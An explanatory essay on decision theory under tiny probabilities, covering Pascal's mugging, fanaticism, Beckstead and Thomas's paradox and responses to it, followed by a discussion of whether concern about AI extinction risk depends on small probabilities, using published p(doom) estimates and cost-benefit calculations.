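A forecaster with a perfect record still has to decide what to do about her forecasts. If she gives a flood a 40% chance, nearly everyone agrees that she should move her furniture upstairs. People disagree far more about a one-in-a-billion chance of something a billion times worse. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, examines such cases by stipulating the probabilities and asking what follows. (Whether concern about AI depends on small probabilities is a separate question.)

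### Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet their lives on God's existence, because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs a finite loss. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, pointed out that the same problem arises with finite numbers if they are large enough. He imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside the universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

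The threat is extremely unlikely to be genuine, but a common formal version of Occam's razor doesn't make it unlikely enough to offset the number of victims. It makes a hypothesis less probable the longer its shortest description is, and a very large number can have a very short description. Suppose each extra symbol makes a story a thousand times less likely. Adding one arrow then makes the mugger's story a thousand times less likely but multiplies the victims by far more than a thousand, so the expected number of deaths grows as his story gets wilder.

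Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, but he had no theory that explained why he was right to refuse. He worried about a machine that followed the calculation without such a check.

Some of his readers replied that the possibilities cancel out, since refusing to pay might just as easily save all those people. Another answered that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance would predict. With so many lives at stake, even the slightest imbalance makes paying look better. A more promising reply is that anyone who gives in to such threats will receive more of them. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a LessWrong post from 2010, says that a person can resolve Yudkowsky's version by committing in advance to ignore all blackmail. But this doesn't help when the stranger offers a reward instead of making a threat.

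That is the version in Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, a short dialogue. The mugger has forgotten his weapon, so he proposes a deal. Pascal's wallet contains 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him. If he hands it over, the mugger will use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do this at 1 in 10 quadrillion. He values every happy day equally, so his expected gain is

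10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99 happy days.

He can't find a mistake in the mathematics, and he gives up the wallet.

Pascal's mugging can arise without magic. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub argues for a free pint by citing plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act affects it. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a LessWrong post from 2015, complains that people now use the term for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes. That usage is too broad, because a 1% chance of a large disaster is a good reason to buy insurance.

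### The devil's trades

In formal terms, fanaticism about small probabilities is the view that for every value *v* above zero and every probability ε above zero, there is a finite value *V* such that

*V* with probability ε, and otherwise nothing, is better than *v* for certain.

*V* can depend on *v* and ε, so a fanatic in this sense may still turn down many bad gambles. Maximizing expected value leads to this view when value has no limit, because the gamble has the higher expected value whenever *V* is greater than *v*/ε. For example, a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of success has to offer more than 10¹⁰⁹ lives saved to beat saving a billion lives for certain.

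*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how a person can reach the same view without mentioning expected value. Suppose you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999². Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. It seems absurdly cautious to refuse ten times as much life because of a 0.1% reduction in your chances.

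After 693 trades you have about an even chance of getting anything. After 50,000 trades, your ticket is good for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, with a probability of

0.999⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻²²,

or about 2 in 10²². You will almost certainly die that night, although you could have had another year.

The argument has two premises:

1. Each ticket is better than the one before it.
2. If C is better than B, and B is better than A, then C is better than A. (This property is called transitivity.)

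So the last ticket is better than God's. Starting from any sure benefit, enough small reductions will bring the probability below any ε you choose, and if a larger prize can compensate for each reduction, the result is fanaticism. A person therefore has to accept the last ticket, refuse at least one trade, or give up transitivity.

Some philosophers give up transitivity, an option that Beckstead and Thomas largely set aside. Someone who does so can prefer each ticket to the one before it and still prefer God's original ticket to the last one. But after 50,000 trades she would pay the devil a small fee to get God's ticket back, and she would then have the same reasons to start trading again.

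Refusing a trade means that at some point no prize, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in probability, even though refusing sounds more sensible. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and they argue against it with a further example. Suppose that a timid person sees a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives as no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number. The 10% chance can be split into a 9.9% chance and a 0.1% chance, each of saving 1,000 lives. The gamble then changes in steps, each of which multiplies the lives saved in the 9.9% case by ten and reduces the lives saved in the 0.1% case by one. Every step looks like a great improvement. After 1,000 steps, the gamble has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. The timid person has to deny that this is better than the original gamble, so she must think that at least one of the steps was not an improvement.

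### Wilkinson's defence and Russell's doubts

The philosopher Wilkinson accepts the final ticket in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He imagines a donor who can spend $2,000 either to prevent one death from malaria for certain or to fund speculative research with a minute chance, perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Wilkinson finds it intuitively wrong to choose the research, but he doesn't trust that intuition. He cites a study in which many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. If people intuitively treat a 1% chance as zero, their intuitions are a poor guide to smaller chances.

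One of his arguments concerns scale. Suppose that some prize at probability ε is better than saving one life for certain, but that no prize at ε is better than saving ten. Multiplying both the prize and the number of lives saved by ten would then reverse the ranking, which seems arbitrary if every life is worth the same. An opponent of fanaticism could avoid the reversal by saying that no prize at ε is better than any sure benefit, however small. But then there must be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no prize at the lower one, however large, is better than a tiny benefit at the higher one.

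Wilkinson's strongest argument depends on what people don't know about the rest of the universe. Suppose Maya can save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 1,000. She judges outcomes by the total value of everything that ever happens, and she is unsure of that total because she knows little about the ancient Indus Valley. Her best guess is equally likely to be too high or too low by any given amount. The chance that it is off by more than a given amount falls by about 63% each time that amount grows by 1,000 lives' worth of value. The table shows her chance of reaching three possible totals.

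| Total value compared with her best guess | Save one life for certain | 1% chance of saving 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 2,000 lives' worth below | 93.24% | 93.28% |
| At least equal | 50.05% | 50.32% |
| At least 2,000 lives' worth above | 6.77% | 6.88% |

The gamble gives her a better chance of reaching every possible total, not just these three. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance, and very few of them think it reasonable to prefer a dominated option. Maya should therefore take the gamble, even if she would have refused it on its own. With wide enough uncertainty about the background, a gamble can be dominant in this way however small its probability of success.

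Suppose that years of archaeology would tell Maya exactly how well life in the Indus Valley went. Whatever she found, it would add the same known amount to both options. If she dislikes long shots, she would then judge the gamble no better than saving the one life. So she must prefer the gamble now, even though she knows she would stop preferring it if she learned more. Wilkinson finds this absurd. Someone who accepts fanaticism avoids this conflict because she would take a long shot with a large enough prize whether or not she knew the answer.

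In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) replies that the principle behind this argument also refutes its conclusion. The principle is that if one option would be no better than another whatever you learned, it is no better now. Russell tests it on a variant of the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite.

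A fanatic has to value some game of this kind above every one of its prizes. In such a game, the first prize is so large that a one-in-two chance of it is better than one life for certain. The second is so large that a one-in-four chance of it is better than the first prize for certain, and later prizes follow the same pattern. The whole game includes all these chances, so it is better than each prize.

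Suppose the fanatic is offered two such games that depend on separate coins, one with slightly larger prizes than the other. The game with larger prizes is clearly better. But once he learns which prize it gave, that game is worth only a finite amount to him, and he would rather have a ticket for the other game. This is true whatever the prize was, so Wilkinson's principle implies that the game with larger prizes was not better in the first place.

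Beckstead and Thomas's argument has a similar weakness. It assumes that if one option is better than another, it stays better whatever is happening in a distant galaxy that nobody can affect. Russell shows that this conflicts with stochastic dominance if the number of happy lives is all that matters. Suppose *W* is a St Petersburg game whose prizes are happy lives. An extra coin toss decides which of two further games, *X* and *Y*, gives a single life and which gives twice *W*'s prize minus one. *X* and *Y* each have the same distribution of prizes as *W* with one life taken off every prize, so each is worse than *W*. We should therefore prefer *W*'s prize here and the same prize in the distant galaxy to *X* here and *Y* there. But *X* and *Y* together always give twice *W*'s prize, so the two combinations always give the same total number of lives.

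Both arguments for fanaticism survive in a weaker form if their principles apply only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. But people found the principles convincing because they seemed true in general, and it is hard to explain why they should hold only for those gambles. Russell does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and he thinks every consistent position is very strange. Wilkinson has shown that refusing long shots has serious drawbacks, but not that accepting them has smaller ones. A fanatic who pays the mugger also can't dismiss Pascal's original wager, because he has to prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. An infinite prize is better than the finite one that would already have persuaded him.

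### Ignoring small probabilities

In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon proposed treating any probability below 1 in 10,000 as zero. He noted that a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying in the next 24 hours and doesn't worry about it. The philosopher Bradley Monton has defended a much lower cut-off of about 1 in 2 quadrillion. He argues that people live only once, so they won't face enough gambles at such odds for the rare wins to make up for the losses.

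This is reasonable advice about one's own life. If Pascal met a new mugger every second for 80 years, he would still have only about a 1 in 4 million chance of winning once. Wilkinson answers that how well the whole world goes depends on everyone's choices. If all eight billion people alive did the same, roughly 2,000 of them would win. But this assumes the gambles are independent. If nobody has magic powers, then all the muggers are lying and repeating the payment doesn't help.

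Bostrom's story shows why a cut-off is hard to choose. Monton's cut-off would let Pascal ignore an offer with a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being genuine. If Pascal had put the chance at 1 in a quadrillion, he would have had to count the promised days in full. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* tries to base a less arbitrary cut-off on an assumption behind expected utility theory, but concedes that some arbitrariness remains.

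It is also unclear how finely to divide outcomes when deciding which are too unlikely to count. Every order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, so a person who ignored every outcome that unlikely would ignore every possible order. Beckstead and Thomas suggest fixing this by disregarding only the very best and very worst outcomes, except to break ties. But this makes the probability cut-off matter even more, because creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it would be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

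Petra Kosonen, a philosopher who has written several papers on the proposal, describes an asteroid that many defence systems could try to stop, each with a tiny chance of success. Suppose there are 100,000 systems, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance. If all of them fire, the chance that at least one hits is about 99.3%. But if every crew follows Buffon and ignores its own chance, none of them fires, because firing has a cost, and everybody dies. The crews could avoid this by considering what they can achieve together, but then somebody must decide which choices to group together. According to a summary of Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, she also argues that ignoring small probabilities doesn't defeat the case for giving great weight to the far future.

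People who ignore small probabilities can also change their minds in ways they could have foreseen. Suppose a ticket must survive two draws to win, the first with a 1 in 100 chance and the second with a 1 in 200 chance. Its overall chance is 1 in 20,000, so someone who follows Buffon in ignoring chances that small would sell it for a penny, even though he knows he would pay a great deal to have it back if it survived the first draw. Kosonen argues that traders could exploit such reversals to take his money.

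### A ceiling on value

Someone who puts a ceiling on value counts every probability but denies that outcomes can be valuable without limit. Suppose that *n* extra happy days are worth

*n* ÷ (1 + *n*/1,000,000).

The value of a few days is then almost equal to their number, and the value of any number of days is at most a million. The mugger's offer has an expected value of at most 1,000,000 × 10⁻¹⁶, or a ten-billionth of a day, so Pascal keeps his wallet. On his deathbed he accepts the devil's first seven trades and then stops, which leaves him a 99.3% chance of living ten million more years.

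Pascal's choices are sensible up to this point, but from here on no number of extra years would persuade him to accept another 0.1% reduction in his chances. Beckstead and Thomas add a more extreme example, in which a person is so close to the ceiling that extra years hardly count. He will get either 10¹⁰ happy years or an hour of misery, depending on a coin flip. He would refuse to raise the good outcome to 10⁸⁰ years if it meant adding one second to the misery.

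A ceiling on value is easier to accept for one person's life than for a whole population. Someone might well have had enough happiness after ten million years, but the millionth child saved from malaria gains as much as the first. With a ceiling on the total value of the universe, ending extreme poverty on Earth would have almost no value if enough happy civilisations had lived elsewhere.

Another problem is that a long shot can still be the better choice when total value has a ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are nearly certain that the past was also wonderful. If the historians are right, total value is close to the ceiling, and a benefit for everyone alive adds almost nothing. A policy that helps only a few people, and only if the historians are the victims of a conspiracy, could then be the better choice. To protect people from threats as well as promises,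 the theory also needs a limit on how bad things can get. In a world near that limit, torturing another million people would make things hardly any worse.

### Letting background uncertainty decide

The philosopher Christian Tarsney starts from the effect in Maya's table. His theory requires people only to avoid stochastically dominated options. If they knew everything about the world except the result of one gamble, this rule would let them accept or refuse almost any long shot. But they are very uncertain about how much value there is in the rest of the universe, so the rule requires them to accept many gambles with a high expected value.

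It doesn't force them to accept every such gamble. If Maya's chance of success were less than about 1 in 1,000, no prize would be large enough for the gamble to dominate, because saving one life for certain would give her a slightly better chance of avoiding the very worst totals. If her uncertainty were a thousand times wider, the limit would be about 1 in a million. In Tarsney's theory, the cut-off therefore depends on how uncertain a person is, so no one has to choose it. Wilkinson reports that Tarsney expects that, given their real uncertainty about the universe, people would be required to take many gambles with chances of 1 in a billion, and probably much lower ones.

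Below the limit, the theory gives very little guidance, because the gamble and the sure benefit are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Pascal may keep his wallet or hand it over, so Russell calls this rejection of fanaticism half-hearted. Wilkinson's objection about the Indus Valley also applies, since Maya could escape a duty to gamble by doing enough archaeology. And the background matters only to someone who cares about the total value of the world. If Maya cares only about the difference she makes, she again faces the choice between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving 1,000.

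### Doubting the estimate

The answers so far take the probabilities and prizes as given. We have to accept them for the devil's tickets, because they are part of the story, but we can question how likely the mugger is to keep his word. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal sensibly says at first that the mugger is much less likely to repay 20,000 livres than 100. His mistake comes later, when he assigns the same probability to the mugger keeping any promise, however extravagant. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more.

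The economist Robin Hanson offered a reason why it should fall that fast in a 2007 comment on Yudkowsky's post. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* credits him with the idea, known as the leverage penalty. In a world of *N* people, only a few can be in a position to decide what happens to all the others, so the chance that you are one of them is around 1/*N*. If the rest of the mugger's story has a probability *p*, the expected number of deaths is

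*N* × (1/*N*) × *p* = *p*.

With *p* at one in a trillion, this is a trillionth of a death, whether the mugger threatens a thousand people or 3↑↑↑↑3.

Yudkowsky later objected that such a penalty could make a person impossible to convince. If the mugger tore open the sky to prove his powers, a witness with even a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of hallucinating this couldn't count it as evidence stronger than 10²⁰ to 1, which is far too weak to overcome a penalty of 3↑↑↑↑3. The penalty also doesn't directly apply to Bostrom's version, in which all the happy days go to Pascal himself.

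Ordinary errors are another reason for doubt. Suppose a donor compares 100 equally good charities, using estimates that are right on average but have random errors. If she picks the charity with the highest estimate, that estimate will on average exceed the truth by about 2.5 standard deviations of the error. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. The curse is worst where the estimates are vaguest, because large errors produce the highest estimates. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities.

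Karnofsky proposed a correction in 2011 in a GiveWell post called "Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)". His idea was to combine each estimate with a prior, which describes how good such options usually are. If both the prior and the error follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and the prior has a mean of 0, then

adjusted estimate = estimate × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance).

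Suppose the prior has a variance of 1, and somebody estimates a charity's value at 1,000 with an error whose standard deviation is also 1,000. The adjusted estimate is

1,000 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.001.

An estimate of 10 with an error of 10 comes out at about 0.1, a hundred times higher. So when the error grows in proportion to the claim, larger claims are worth less. Karnofsky's cluster thinking, which limits how much any one calculation can count, has a similar effect without the formula.

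The result depends heavily on the shape of the prior. A normal distribution makes exceptional values almost impossible, while a heavier-tailed one gives them a small but appreciable chance. The table compares the normal prior with two heavier-tailed priors that are also centred on 0. One is a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to have a variance of 1, like the normal. The other is a Cauchy distribution, which puts half its probability between −1 and 1 but has tails so heavy that its variance is not finite.

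| Prior | Chance that the true value exceeds 1,000 | Estimate of 1,000, error of 1,000 | Estimate of 1,000, error of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | less than 1 in 10²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Student's t | about 1 in 5 billion | 0.001 | about 960 |
| Cauchy | about 1 in 3,000 | 0.95 | about 980 |

When the error is as large as the estimate, the t-distribution prior gives the same answer as the normal prior, because evidence this vague can't show that a charity is a rare exception. The Cauchy prior gives an answer nearly a thousand times higher. With the more precise estimate, both heavy-tailed priors imply that the charity is extraordinary, while the normal prior still implies that nearly all of its apparent value is error.

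So a donor who uses Karnofsky's formula needs evidence that the value of the things she is comparing follows a bell curve. If a few charities are hundreds of times better than the rest, using the formula will lead her to overlook them. She also can't assume that some such adjustment will always justify refusing the mugger. Under the version of Occam's razor that worried Yudkowsky, the probability of enormous stakes falls even more slowly than under the Cauchy prior, and the expected value has no finite limit to shrink towards.

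## Whether concern about AI depends on small probabilities

Critics often compare the case for worrying about AI to Pascal's mugging because both involve enormous stakes. In Pascal's mugging, the chance that the stranger is telling the truth is tiny by design. People who worry about AI reply that the comparison fails because the probabilities they have in mind are large.

Yudkowsky complained about such comparisons in March 2009, in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*. He had remarked over lunch that humanity might have an infinite future if current physics is mistaken, and somebody asked whether that was a form of Pascal's Wager. Yudkowsky thinks the wager fails because the Christian God is so improbable and an equally improbable God might punish the belief that this one rewards, not because the prize is so large. But people who hear about a huge prize recognise the wager and assume that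 the rest of it applies too. They reason that the argument would work even if the probability were tiny, wrongly conclude that the probability is tiny, and stop thinking about it. His examples were physics and cryonics, but people can make the same mistake about AI.

### The probabilities people give

*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that concern about AI doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. Its author asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade, and they said 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. Nobody said that the chance was one in a sextillion but that the future was big enough to make up for it. The author reluctantly guesses 1%, about the share of people who have red hair. The post concedes that the numbers from people in AI safety are bound to be high, because people who expect extinction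 go to work on preventing it.

Other estimates are easier to date. Alexander listed his in *My AI Opinions* in June 2026, and Fortune (2026) quoted Hubinger's three months later. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* includes two older figures, one from the philosopher Toby Ord.

| Who and when | Outcome | Time span | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | Next 100 years | 10% |
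| Median machine learning researcher in a survey, 2022 | Human extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | None given | 5% |
| Scott Alexander, June 2026 | The first AIs that people could no longer stop "want to eliminate the human population" | None given | 20% |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | "within the next decade" | "greater than 10 percent" |

These figures are softer than they look. Alexander says his could be a few points higher or lower depending on whether governments pause AI development, but he rounds to 20% because people get annoyed by numbers like 18%. He admits he may also be attached to a figure that sounds neither too high nor too low. It doesn't cover everything that counts as an existential catastrophe, either. If the AIs spare humanity, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails its potential, such as a dictatorship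 or a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. Together these come to

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%.

Survey answers also vary with the wording. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and depending on the question, between 38% and 51% put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or higher.

Even so, the lowest figure in the table is 500 trillion times the chance that Pascal gave the mugger in Bostrom's dialogue. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100 is about 1 in 260, which is the kind of risk people buy insurance against. Critics also treat the estimates as large. Pinker points out that by Alexander's published figures, which range from one in five to one in three, extinction is more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found Hubinger's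 statement more shocking than the resignation that prompted it.

These estimates may be far too high, but that would make the people who give them overconfident, not fanatical about small probabilities.

Some arguments rely on even weaker premises. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* asks its readers to accept only a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop a technology that they can't be confident of surviving. This is easier to accept than a 1% chance of extinction, because such a technology could still turn out to be harmless. The premise also supports a milder conclusion, that the danger warrants urgent investigation and some precautions.

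### Fermi's ten per cent

Yudkowsky went further in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), writing that people who stake their lives on long shots, such as odds of 1 in 10,000, are "almost certainly doomed in practice", however large the prize. He disowned all arguments about existential risk that rely on such odds. He thought they were bad and also unnecessary, because someone who wants to protect humanity can always find a more probable danger to work on.

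But he also thought that people invent small probabilities to avoid having to act, and gave the physicist Enrico Fermi as an example. Leo Szilard had realised that splitting uranium might start a chain reaction and make a bomb possible. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" When Isidor Rabi pressed him, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, then said that by remote he meant 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

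Yudkowsky took the story as a lesson about how Fermi arrived at 10%, though most people take it as a lesson in multiplying probabilities by stakes. He knew of no physical reason to think a chain reaction unlikely, and he suspected that Fermi was trying to appear soberly skeptical. If Fermi had foreseen Rabi's reply, he might have said 1%, or one in ten thousand. So anyone who refuses to act on tiny probabilities must also reject clever arguments for calling a probability tiny, or they could dismiss any danger they like.

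This is a fair warning to sceptics, but the example favours Yudkowsky's argument because the bomb worked. He tests rules of reasoning by asking whether following them would ruin a planet that really was in danger. He would also need to ask what happens when people follow the same rules on a planet that isn't in danger, where many sincere people are sure they have seen a danger as large as the one Szilard saw and nearly all of them are wrong.

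### Arguments that did use minute probabilities

Some advocates have nevertheless argued in just the way Yudkowsky disowned. Karnofsky had objected to one such argument in his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute. The best-known example came a year later, in Bostrom's paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He supposed that the Earth remains habitable for another billion years and that a billion people live on it at any one time. If each of them lives for a century, this makes

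10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶ lives.

Reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10⁸ lives, a hundred million.

Bostrom called this conservative because it ignores space settlement and digital minds. When he included them, he estimated that the future could hold at least 10⁵⁴ years of life, and he allowed only a 1% chance that this estimate was right. He concluded that reducing existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, which is 10²⁰ lives. His own figures imply far more. If a life lasts a century, they give

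10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives,

ten billion times what he claimed. The slip makes no difference to the conclusion. If he had erred by the same factor in the other direction, and the true value were only 10¹⁰ lives, the minute reduction would still have beaten saving a billion people from certain death. Critics distrust the argument because it is so insensitive to its own numbers.

Bostrom's tiny number was the change in the risk, not the risk itself. A defender who cites Hubinger's 10% figure therefore doesn't address Bostrom's argument, because a 10% risk can be almost impossible to reduce.

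Concern about AI can also depend on a tiny probability if it is based on how many people might live in the future. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post objected that septillions of people are unlikely ever to live, and even less likely to if extinction is probable soon. A high p(doom) therefore makes the comparison with Pascal more apt for anyone whose reasons depend on those people.

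The philosopher Thorstad argues in a series of posts, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, that advocates have inflated the value of reducing existential risk. He begins with cumulative risk. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ people will live only if humanity survives ten million centuries, but most projects affect the risk in this one. If the chance of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity will survive four more centuries on average (0.8 ÷ 0.2). Removing all of this century's risk would raise the average to five. If the chance were 1% in every century, the average would rise from 99 to 100. Either way, the gain is one century, or roughly ten billion lives at today's population, a millionth of 10¹⁶.

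We can only get near Bostrom's figure by assuming that the danger will soon fall and stay low. Even a 50% chance of surviving ten million centuries requires an average risk of about 1 in 14 million per century. Many people who fear AI expect something like this. They think a superintelligence that shared human goals could prevent other disasters, and that once people had settled around distant stars, no single catastrophe could reach them all.

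They may be right, but this further claim needs its own probability. If lasting safety has a 1% chance, the expected number of future people is still 10¹⁴. That number falls to roughly the number of people who live in a single century only if the chance is below about one in a million, and few people could justify so low a figure. The far future therefore still has a great deal of weight in the calculation despite Thorstad's objection, but most of this weight comes from a scenario whose probability nobody knows how to estimate.

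### Counting only people alive today

In an argument first published in 2023, Shulman and Thornley say that governments don't need to resolve any of this. They say the longtermist case "overshoots" because governments that followed it would demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minute reductions in existential risk, and voters would refuse. They propose that governments use standard cost-benefit analysis, which would justify far more spending on preventing catastrophes even if future generations didn't matter.

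They start from Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 17%,

or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, out of a world population below nine billion. An American's chance of dying in one during the next decade is therefore about 1%, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

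This probably counts too many deaths from AI, because Ord's 10% includes futures in which people survive but have no power. The risk may also be lower in this decade than in later ones, as Shulman and Thornley acknowledge. But a simple calculation shows that their conclusion holds even if the estimate is quite far off.

Suppose that a programme of testing and research would lower the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000, for example from 5% to 4.99%. In a country of 340 million people, it would save

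340,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 34,000 expected lives.

Economists value such benefits by what people pay to reduce small risks to themselves. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use somewhat higher figures. At $10 million a life, the programme is worth $340 billion, or $1,000 for each inhabitant, without counting any benefit to future generations or people in other countries.

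The programme will almost certainly save no one, since it has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing anything, whereas a road safety law saves a fairly predictable number of people every year. But the two are equally good for an individual citizen if each lowers her chance of dying by 1 in 10,000. American roads kill around 40,000 people a year, so her annual risk of dying on them is slightly higher than that. If her government should pay to make the roads safer, it is hard to see why it should ignore the risk the programme addresses.

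The 1 in 10,000 reduction in risk is the doubtful number, because no programme can remove more risk than there is. If the total risk is 5%, the programme has to eliminate a five-hundredth of it, which seems modest. If the total is 0.38%, it has to eliminate about a thirty-eighth. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million would expect even a programme that ended it completely to save only 340 American lives, worth $3.4 billion. That would justify some research, but not much else. So the total risk matters a lot here, although it made hardly any difference to Bostrom's calculation.

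$340 billion is also only about 1% of what the American economy produces in a year. A ban on superintelligence could easily cost more, because it would delay whatever medicines and wealth the technology might bring. To justify a ban, its supporters therefore have to claim a much larger reduction in risk. If a ban lowered the risk by five percentage points, it would save 17 million American lives in expectation. At $10 million per life, that is worth $170 trillion, or $500,000 per American. This figure should not be taken literally, because people can't spend money they don't have on their own safety. But living people would clearly have reason to make very large sacrifices for such a reduction.

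A ban or a pause has its own dangers, which should be counted too. Alexander supports a pause "nervously but committedly". He guesses that during a 30-year pause humanity would have a 5% chance of destroying itself with biological weapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through social decline. He calls these fake numbers and notices that they add up to almost as much as his p(doom). He still thinks a long pause would probably be worth it and a five-year pause is an easy choice. Others could disagree with every figure, but none of them is a tiny probability.

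### One researcher's share

A government can fund the whole reduction of 1 in 10,000, but a person choosing a career can contribute only a small part of it. If the reduction requires 1,000 researchers who contribute equally, each of them lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million. In expectation, that saves 34 American lives, more than most doctors can hope to save. But a researcher who takes the job for that reason is acting on a probability that most people would call negligible.

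Voters also act on small probabilities. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated in 2012 that the average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. In a few closely fought states the chance was about 1 in 10 million, the same as the researcher's figure. Many people vote because the result matters to the whole country, and hardly anyone considers this a case of Pascal's mugging.

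In a note added to his 2013 post, Yudkowsky argued that when many people work on something that succeeds or fails as a whole, each person necessarily adds only a little to the probability of success, and that this alone does not make the work a Pascal's Wager. In his view, it would be one only if the whole effort had a tiny chance of success and somebody used the size of the possible benefit to end the discussion.

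So it helps to consider everyone's contributions together. The votes in an election always add up to a result, but if the mugger is lying, payments to him achieve nothing, however many people pay. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that another mark of a Pascalian probability is being too small for anyone to assert meaningfully. A person's chance of winning the lottery is tiny, but it isn't Pascalian, because we know how lotteries work.

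By these standards, whether a researcher is relying on a small probability depends on how much the field as a whole can reduce the risk. If 1,000 people can together reduce it by only 1 in 10,000, the field itself is a long shot, though its odds are still far better than the mugger's. Alexander is much more hopeful. He thinks p(doom) would be 20 percentage points lower with a really good alignment team that had plenty of computing power and time than with a mediocre team rushed by its company. If the good team had 1,000 members, each would account for a reduction of 1 in 5,000 on average. People wear seat belts even though the chance that one will matter on a single journey is smaller than that.

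Voters have two advantages over researchers, however. They know which candidate their vote helps, whereas safety research can make AI more useful and so speed up its development. Suppose that a researcher's work will change the risk by 1 in 10 million, but has a 40% chance of changing it in the wrong direction. The expected benefit is then

(0.6 − 0.4) ÷ 10,000,000 = 1 in 50 million,

and at 50% it disappears. Political scientists can also estimate a voter's influence from polls and past elections, while nobody has a record of prevented extinctions to learn from. The researcher's choice has the structure of voting, but the evidence behind it is much weaker. More evidence about whether the research works would help him more than a larger estimate of the stakes.

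### Where the far future makes a difference

Donors have to compare AI safety with other causes, and here it becomes clear which conclusions depend on future people. Suppose that a malaria charity saves a life for $5,000, so that $1 million saves 200. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, $1 million spent on AI safety does equally well if it lowers the chance of extinction by

200 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 40 million.

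This standard is demanding but not absurd. At that rate, a reduction of 1 in 10,000 would cost $4 billion. A donor who thinks that AI safety can do better has a reason to prefer it even if she cares only about people alive today.

If she counts Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives in full, the standard drops to 1 in 50 trillion. For any effect between the two figures, AI safety is the better choice only on longtermist grounds, and only if Thorstad's objection doesn't reduce the number of lives too much. Longtermism alone doesn't make her fanatical about small probabilities. To be fanatical, she would have to be willing to act on any chance, however small, and she might value the distant future enormously but still refuse to act on a chance of one in a trillion.

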